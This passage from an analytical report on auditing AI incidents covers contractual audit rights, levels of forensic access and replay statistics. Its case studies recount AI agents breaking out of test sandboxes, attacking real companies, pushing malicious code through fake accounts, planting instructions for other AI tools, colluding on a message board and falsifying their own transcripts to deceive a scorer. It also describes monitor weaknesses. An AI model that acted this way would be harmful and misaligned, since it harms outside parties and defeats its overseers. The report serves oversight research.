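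| Response time | The supplier stops deletion within 24 hours and sends the records within five working days | Data protection law normally gives the customer one month to answer a person's request |
| Items | Logs, model and software versions, prompts, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds and change history, plus a chance to rerun the case | A promise of "reasonable cooperation" lets the supplier choose what to send |
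| Retention | Scores, versions and settings for three years; full inputs and outputs for six months, or longer once someone reports a problem | People may complain or sue long after the decision |
| Subcontractors | The supplier obtains matching rights from the companies behind it | A hiring tool's developer cannot pass on records that its model supplier refuses to share |
| Confidentiality | The customer protects secrets but may use the records to answer authorities, courts and affected people | Otherwise the customer might learn the cause and be forbidden to explain it |
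| Cost | The supplier pays for producing the listed records, and for a full audit that finds it at fault | A high fee could make the right useless, while free audits on demand would invite fishing |

The rights should continue after the contract ends. Otherwise an employer that leaves a supplier because of a fault would lose the means to investigate that fault.

### Why small customers seldom get such a clause

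A large bank can negotiate these terms, and EU law strengthens its position. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. A shop with twelve employees usually accepts a supplier's standard terms online. Its owner may not think of audit rights until an applicant complains, and the supplier has little reason to change its terms for one small customer.

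The supplier's best argument against providing case records is the cost. Suppose a customer pays €200 a month for a hiring tool, and retrieving and checking the records of one case takes three days of staff time at €1,000 a day. A single request then costs the supplier €3,000, more than the €2,400 the customer pays in a year.

The same sum is small when spread across all customers. If the supplier has 20,000 customers and 1% make a request each year, it spends €600,000, or 1.25% of its €48 million revenue. It could offer every customer a basic right to records and cover the cost by raising the monthly price by €2.50. Automated retrieval would make this cheaper. But a competitor that didn't offer this right could charge slightly less, and many buyers would not notice what they had given up. A legal minimum would prevent that, as it does for banks. When the same fault affects several small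 customers, they could also share the cost of a joint audit through a trade association.

### Private claims and regulators compared

The main advantage of private access is that it does not depend on political will. An injured person can sue even if a regulator lacks the staff to investigate, is reluctant to offend a large company or sees no breach of its own rules. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants' experts recovered the crash data. Lawyers who take a share of any award can also make claims affordable for people who could not pay by the hour.

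Those lawyers choose cases with large damages. Marta's broken hip might justify paying an expert €15,000 to examine the app, but CK's contract was worth only €10 a month. In many European countries, the loser also pays part of the winner's legal costs. When the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, it worried that high up-front costs and longer proceedings could deter victims of AI from claiming at all (quoted by Watson Farley & Williams). Consumer organisations can bring some claims together, which helps when one fault does a little harm to each of thousands of people. A regulator is better placed to find such a fault, since those people may not know about one another.

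Court cases are also slow. In 2025, CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 ruling. A regulator can take years too, but it can demand records without first suing, and can order a company to change a system that is still harming people. A court hearing a compensation claim mostly decides what the company owes for harm already done.

Claimants may also settle for money before their evidence is heard in court. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. In 2020, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without deciding liability, published findings on both the limits of Autopilot and Huang's distraction by a game on his phone. His family settled their lawsuit in April 2024, just before the trial, and Tesla kept the amount confidential. The family was entitled to settle, but a jury never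 weighed the evidence in public. The new Product Liability Directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts, but not settlements.

A regulator's investigation and a lawsuit can help each other. If a regulator finds that an app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury Marta suffered, she can use the finding to have a court presume that the app was defective. Her lawsuit may also uncover a fault that the regulator missed. To protect other users, the law has to let her give the evidence to the regulator even if she settles and signs a confidentiality agreement.

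## How much access investigators need to find the cause

How much access investigators need depends on what they are trying to find out. A court can get Marta the log of her insulin app, which would show what the app recommended. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, which might help explain why the model produced a particular recommendation.

### Three levels of access

With black-box access, investigators can only give a system inputs and look at its outputs. Grey-box access adds its logs, settings, standing instructions and any documents it searched. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights, as well as the data and process the developer used to train it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, whose August 2026 process model for AI forensics builds on these levels, note that access in practice is often patchy. An investigator may have the weights but not the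 training data.

| Question | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Only as far as someone kept the outputs | Usually, from logs and transcripts | Adds little |
| Does it recur? | Yes, if the same version is still available | Yes, under the recorded conditions | Yes, on a preserved copy |
| What in the system produced it? | Mostly guesswork | Can separate the instructions, documents and tools from the model | Can also examine the model's internal calculations |
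| How did training lead to it? | No | No | Sometimes |
| Does the fix work? | Only for the cases investigators think of testing | Also shows whether the fix ran in live use | May also show whether the fault is still in the model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors should establish why a system behaves as it does as well as what it does, and that this requires methods that look inside the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, contributed to the paper.

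Investigators don't always need everything that a level of access includes, however. To find the cause of the hospital algorithm's bias, Obermeyer and colleagues needed only one piece of white-box information, that the developer had trained it to predict costs. Requesting that one fact is much easier to justify than requesting everything.

### One incident, three sets of evidence

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, an AI financial agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate, each with access to different evidence. One possible cause is fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular kind of work.

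| Investigator | Evidence it can collect | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's supplier (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning examples and training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led the model to steer clients | High |
| The firm (grey-box) | Logs, instructions, client conversations, the document store, and records of tool calls and payment checks | The false document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the payment checks ran as configured | Medium |
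| The regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs, and whatever the firm hands over | The agent steered clients systematically, but the cause could lie in the model or in what it read | Low |

The supplier has since changed the model, so the regulator has to rely on a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. Investigators also have to consider the possibility that nobody attacked the system and that it produced harmful advice while working as its developer built it.

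The last column combines different questions. If clients kept their messages, the regulator can be almost certain that the agent recommended the fraudulent product, but it has much less reason to be confident about why the agent did so or whether it would do so again. A report that graded each answer separately would be more useful to a court than one that graded each investigator.

The example also depends on the supplier being candid. The supplier holds the best evidence about the cause, but it has a reason to blame the firm's document store instead of its own training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the people first affected by an incident are often the furthest from the evidence that could explain it. An independent investigator with white-box access could check the supplier's account. The process model was proposed as a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it on a body of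 real investigations.

### Building a timeline and replaying the event

Investigators can begin with a timeline. They gather every timestamped record, correct for clocks that disagree, and arrange the entries in one sequence, noting who supplied each entry and where there are gaps. A timeline can rule out a cause by itself. If the financial agent recommended the fraudulent product at 08:40 and first read the false document at 09:12, the document did not cause that recommendation.

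The timeline also helps investigators choose a point shortly before things went wrong from which to start a replay. They restore the model version, settings, instructions and documents in use at the time, and replace the real tools with simulated ones so that the agent cannot make another payment. Then they let the agent continue from that point.

Because a language model's answers vary, a single replay that goes well is almost worthless as evidence. If the agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all look normal is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, investigators need

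n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so investigators need 299 runs. They need 29 if the agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, and 2,995 if it misbehaves in 0.1%.

The same calculation applies to testing a fix. If the agent misbehaved in 10% of runs before a repair, 29 clean runs afterwards are good evidence that the rate has fallen below 10%, but weak evidence that it has fallen below 1%. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would have about a 75% chance of passing all 29.

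A single run can mislead investigators. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised in its reasoning that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so someone who read only the original transcript might have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop in such cases.

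Replaying long tasks takes a lot of computer time. The runs in those incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so 299 complete reruns of even a 10-hour task would take almost 3,000 hours. Starting shortly before the decisive step takes less time, but investigators can't learn from it how the agent got to that point.

### Changing one condition at a time

Once investigators can reproduce the behaviour, they can change one condition and count how often it recurs. Suppose the financial agent recommends the fraudulent product in 24 of 200 replays. It still does so in 22 of 200 without the false document, a difference that could easily be chance. It does so in none of 200 with the previous version of the model. The firm now has good reason to suspect the model update and can ask the supplier what changed. The firm needs only grey-box access for these tests, provided the supplier still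 offers the old version.

This method can miss causes that duplicate each other. If the document and the update were each enough to produce the behaviour, removing either one alone would not stop it, and the firm might wrongly rule out both. The firm should also try removing them together.

Anthropic used such changes to distinguish two failures that looked alike. Its Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in an exercise. The model's reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the task. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

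In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic added clues that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer rules about authorised targets might have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack, but better evidence that the internet was real would probably not have stopped Mythos 5 unless it was unambiguous.

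These tests changed Anthropic's account. In July, based on a straightforward reading of the transcripts, it had wrongly blamed operational failures because the models appeared to mistake real targets for simulated ones. It later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

### Searching the training data and retraining

To find out how training led to a behaviour, investigators can search the training data for examples that resemble it. They can also estimate statistically how much each example contributed to a particular output, or compare the model's weights with those of an earlier version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that for large models these methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Results from these methods are better treated as leads than as proof.

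A stronger test is to train the model again without the suspicious examples, keep everything else the same, and replay the incident on both versions. If only the original misbehaves, the examples probably mattered. Because training involves chance, investigators should ideally train several copies of each version and compare them. A bank could do this quickly with a small credit-scoring model. For a frontier model, full retraining would usually be far too expensive, so a developer might repeat only the final stage or use a smaller model, and the result might not hold for the original model.

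Anthropic searched its training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. It found examples during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a definitive root cause. Adding more training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Such exercises may therefore be a remedy, but this does not establish that a lack of them caused the incidents. Nobody had better access to this training than Anthropic, so even complete white-box access may not be enough to find the cause.

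### The attack during a UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026, during a test that asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

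In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project to approve the code. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. A human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

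In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. In AISI's October 2026 report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the model. When an agent's transcript grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers recreated such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real.

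The researchers used the edited summaries in two ways. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated its tools' replies, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of its task. With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions.

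They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The summary also still contained statements that contradicted the additions, and an operator would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions. We can't use this result to estimate how often Mythos 5 would disobey a clear order from its operator, but the result does make it unlikely that the model attacked only because it lacked information.

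Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. This imbalance may be partly because the maintainer was real, so sound evidence for that answer was easier to find. However, Mythos 5 made more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

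The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay study often continued the attack even though, when asked under the same conditions, they said it would harm real people. The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did.

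Anthropic's separate analysis also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models' training may have improved, or they may have noticed more often that they were being tested. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models mentioned this far more often. AISI could not distinguish between the two explanations using its replays.

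AISI also could not determine how training had produced the behaviour, because it had no detailed information about the training. It had the transcripts, the models' full written reasoning and the ability to rerun the models, which is close to grey-box access. That was enough to reconstruct the attack, repeat it and rule out a simple misunderstanding.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo sees three problems with this. Some of the worst failures may occur while a company is still using a model internally, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as well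 as the model. And a model that notices a test may behave better than usual.

The point about procedures is the best argument for employee-like access. A developer could address the first problem by sending evaluators earlier versions of a model, but sending them its whole monitoring system would be much harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from METR's test of Anthropic's monitors. By changing a single setting, METR's researcher could make the company's software misclassify the activity of internal agents, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said this flaw was far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

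A model may still recognise a test when evaluators have employee-like access, but those evaluators could also read transcripts of its ordinary work and use white-box methods to look for signs that it is behaving well only because it is being tested.

After an incident, evaluators who already work at the company can start sooner because they know its systems and have signed the necessary agreements. They may also find gaps in the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. While assembling material for an independent investigation by METR, it noticed that it had missed some transcripts, and only then, in August, did it find the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

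Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it wants to do the work. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work, but the agreed rules restrict what Apollo may access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of that promise.

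### The risk of letting outsiders in

Every outsider with access is another person a thief could target, and evaluators' security can fail. In August, METR (2026) described two such failures. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently turned off that requirement. An attacker found the server and got an agent to hand over the key it used to access an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 in credits.

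METR did not notice sooner because its evaluations often use models heavily and the developer had supplied free credits with no spending limit. The key gave access only to public models.

The second incident exposed more sensitive material. In early May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also included some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher discovered the flaw and told METR. The hackers had tried the same part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they had noticed the flaw or obtained private data.

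METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services onto separate infrastructure and expanded its monitoring. It considers both incidents near misses. Its account is based on an investigation it ran with a security consultancy. METR showed the text to AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes afterward.

Both failures involved material on METR's side, including a key and a database, so they are a better argument against sending sensitive material to evaluators than against letting evaluators onto the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues similarly note that remote testing often exposes access credentials over the internet, and that a thief could use them to reach a model.

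Working on site creates different risks, because evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems outside their investigation, and they can remember what they learn even if they take nothing with them. Other fields have precautions that AI companies could adopt. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent lawsuits, experts examine source code on secured computers at the offices of the owner's lawyers, who log each visit and don't let any copies leave.

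An AI developer could give investigators a supervised room and company laptops that cannot copy files elsewhere. It could limit their accounts to the systems under investigation, record what they open, and check their notes for secrets before they leave. Investigators would still remember some of what they saw, so a contract could bar them from working for a competitor for a period. Certain senior American bank examiners already face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised.

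Supervision can also obstruct an investigation. An engineer is less likely to say that a manager ignored a warning if someone from the company is in the room. Investigators should be able to interview staff in private, even if an escort accompanies them when they use the company's computers. The company should have to tell them when it removes something from their notes, and why, so that it cannot hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a secret.

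## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. No law entitled the investigators to anything they saw there, so the case shows how much auditors can learn when their access depends on the company's consent.

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed tests with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an agent can exploit security flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to cut them off from one another and from the internet. Some of them began leaving one another messages in a shared software store, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked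 it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

### What the two sides agreed

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that they and OpenAI agreed on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
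2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The question is fair because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched hardest for ways to cheat. But the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a test that others designed.

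OpenAI set the investigation period to run from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the software store, to 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. Nearly all the records the investigators read came from the final week.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth to analyse the evidence with OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except the general scope and terms of the work.

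The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much of its own infrastructure the agents had compromised, and whether its investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had included the last three topics in its proposal for such investigations, published the day before the agreement. The proposal also covered which safeguards were active at the time, according to The Decoder.

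### From 285 transcripts to about 1,300

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and a full copy of the message board late on the last day | Little that they could state with confidence, because they did not know how complete the transcripts were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI had chosen them | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about the ethics of the attack, but also that most of the relevant activity was missing |
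| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had | Which agents had coordinated which projects, and that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts |

OpenAI had assembled the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The broader search used a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved, dated 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the main message board. An outsider can judge what a rule like this might miss much more easily than what company staff might miss when they select transcripts with a long list of keywords.

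The wider evidence allowed the investigators to correct some mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they discovered that it was part of an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

The investigation also changed the accepted explanation of the attack, which had been that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Platformer (*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*) was among the outlets that had believed this. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task before the attack began, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how to fool the scorer, which OpenAI had not actually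 set up to check transcripts.

These two motives overlapped. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack around the peak hour of recruitment found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The distinction matters for preventing another attack because storing a test's answers elsewhere can protect them, but would not stop agents that already have the answers and want to hide how they got them.

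### What 100 messages can prove

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board on their second visit and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those 15 (20%) to a transcript in their set. With so few messages, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%.

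OpenAI repeated the exercise with a more detailed search and traced six of the same 15 messages. In a larger sample of about 300 messages on the attack, it traced 25%. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The investigators had therefore not seen most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set.

They then repeated the test on the new transcripts, using 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. An AI agent traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. It linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the remaining message.

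Suppose agents outside the set had written a share p of all the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 would include no more than one of their messages is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹

This falls to 5% when p is about 4.7%, so the sample is good evidence that agents in the set wrote over 95% of the messages. The investigators say "well over 95%", which is plausible but slightly stronger than this sample alone can establish. For the exact actions, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure between about 86% and 97%. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

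A random sample is much less informative about rare events. If ten crucial messages were hidden among the roughly 63,000 that were not files, a sample of 100 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. The test also could not detect messages that agents had sent through other channels, and the investigators found evidence of several. It could not detect messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July either. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw several attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded.

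### Gaps in the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators could not query the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had helped attack another company, but it ruled out replaying the incident. Although the investigators could read that agents knew the attack was outside their task, they could not test whether a clearer prohibition or a solvable task would have prevented it.

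Messages from before 6 July were also missing. Agents had been using an earlier message board, and their heavy use of the software store caused the store to fail on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the store with a new copy two days later and told the investigators that this had erased the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the change and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline on 5 July. Both statements could be true if the new system started empty and the old messages survived in the preserved storage. Someone would have to examine that storage to find out.

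The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the current time, for example after asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n steps later, the time t₂, their estimate for step k was

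t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × k/n

Suppose the agent saw the time 10:00 and, 20 steps later, 10:10. The formula puts the fifth step at 10:02:30. If the agent had spent the first eight minutes waiting for a program to finish, the fifth step would have come after 10:08.

Wijk and colleagues checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also overrepresented stretches with many known times. The method is accurate enough to follow the attack from day to day, but it may not always show which of two agents had an idea first.

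Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. An agent could make its transcript show one command while its computer ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators cannot rule out more skilful falsification. They argue that if agents had mastered it, some transcripts should show attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but their first search for deception had missed even the obvious cases. In October 2026 METR recommended protecting the tools that record what AI systems do as "security-critical infrastructure".

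The amount of material was another problem. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that had also taken part in the attack.

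These agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

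The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. They checked what they could by hand, which was difficult because the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the work would reduce the risk of collusion, although that model might make similar mistakes.

### What OpenAI's own report covered

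OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

| Subject | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all evidence from the last week | April to late July |
| Agents' reasoning and cooperation | The main subject, with many quotations | A short account |
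| Damage to Hugging Face | An outline, partly based on the companies' accounts | A detailed account, including commands run on 41 production servers and the theft of four private code repositories |
| Compromise of OpenAI's systems | Outside the agreement | Covered up to 19 July |
| Origins in training | Outside the agreement | Cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during training |
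| Safeguards and repairs | Outside the agreement | Covered, with a plan of action |

OpenAI's report includes facts that reflect badly on the company. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An investigation limited to the agents' behaviour would not cover who made that decision or what they knew.

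The report is less convincing about which safeguards would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says it used hindsight to improve its detection of such behaviour, and a monitor adjusted to recognise a known attack will probably recognise it. A better test would use incidents the monitor's designers had not seen. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it does not say in the report that they tested its claim about monitoring.

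In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt the company had given the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

The two reports of 26 August differ on whether tampering affected the records, which matters to any future investigator. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Perhaps OpenAI keeps a separate set of logs that the agents did not affect. Comparing the logs with the 96 falsified transcripts would settle this, but neither report describes doing so.

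### The argument over the limits

Critics objected that the company under investigation had decided what the investigators could examine. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the investigators had only six days, why they could not use the main model, and why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Some of those records were lost because the agents' environments crashed and reset, not because of a decision by OpenAI. Kahn also cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

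On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. Citing *The New York Times*, Blumenthal (2026) said that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether the company had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether they had received the logs for the whole operation. He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so they could have missed these posts even if they had done all the agreed work perfectly. Another senator, Josh Hawley, opened his own investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

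The investigators' published account answers part of Blumenthal's question. On 3 August they proposed that OpenAI provide a broader range of data, but said they could continue without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without the broader data, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. It supplied most of the data they wanted only after the tracing exercise had shown how much was missing.

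Wijk and colleagues nevertheless defend the arrangement. They say OpenAI staff answered questions openly during a busy period, and the company supplied more than a thousand transcripts it described as unredacted and let them return twice. They call this "an excellent precedent". They also worried that treating OpenAI harshly could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They admit that this concern affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

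This is a strong argument for accepting the invitation, because without the investigation the public would have known much less about why the agents acted as they did and might not have known about the falsified transcripts. But the investigators worried about discouraging developers because developers could refuse an investigation, so it is a weaker argument for keeping the current rules.

### What a legal right could have changed

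A legal right to audit could have removed the agreement's limits on the investigation. Investigators could have traced events from the first message boards in May to the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, and asked why staff let the test continue in June. They could also have examined safeguards and training records, although even Anthropic, with full access to its own training data, had not found a definitive cause of similar incidents.

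Some of the missing evidence probably still exists. OpenAI kept the research model in restricted storage, so a regulator could have required the company to run replays in a sealed environment without handing over a copy of the model. The regulator could also have demanded the storage preserved on 5 July and both sets of logs. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when the investigators wanted to check their estimates, which suggests it could have recovered more with enough time and computing power.

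Its operating records might also show why a large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The group included all the main coordinators the investigators had identified in the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but could not find out what.

Auditors whose right to investigate began after the attack could not have recovered unrecorded activity or messages that no longer existed, or detected a falsification that left no trace. To make such a falsification detectable, OpenAI would have needed to keep a second record from the start that the agents could not tamper with.

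With more time, the three investigators could have checked more of the analysis by hand, but legal powers would not have enabled them to read 1,300 transcripts. A public investigator would need more staff and would probably still depend on AI for much of the reading.

One practical advantage of consent was speed. The investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, while staff still remembered the events and were collecting data. The European Commission, by contrast, was still assessing OpenAI's replies to its own inquiry in December. Companies can also agree later to something they excluded at first. After the investigation, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A legal right to audit could still let investigators start by agreement, and compel the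 company to provide whatever it held back.

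## Independence, redaction and what becomes of the findings

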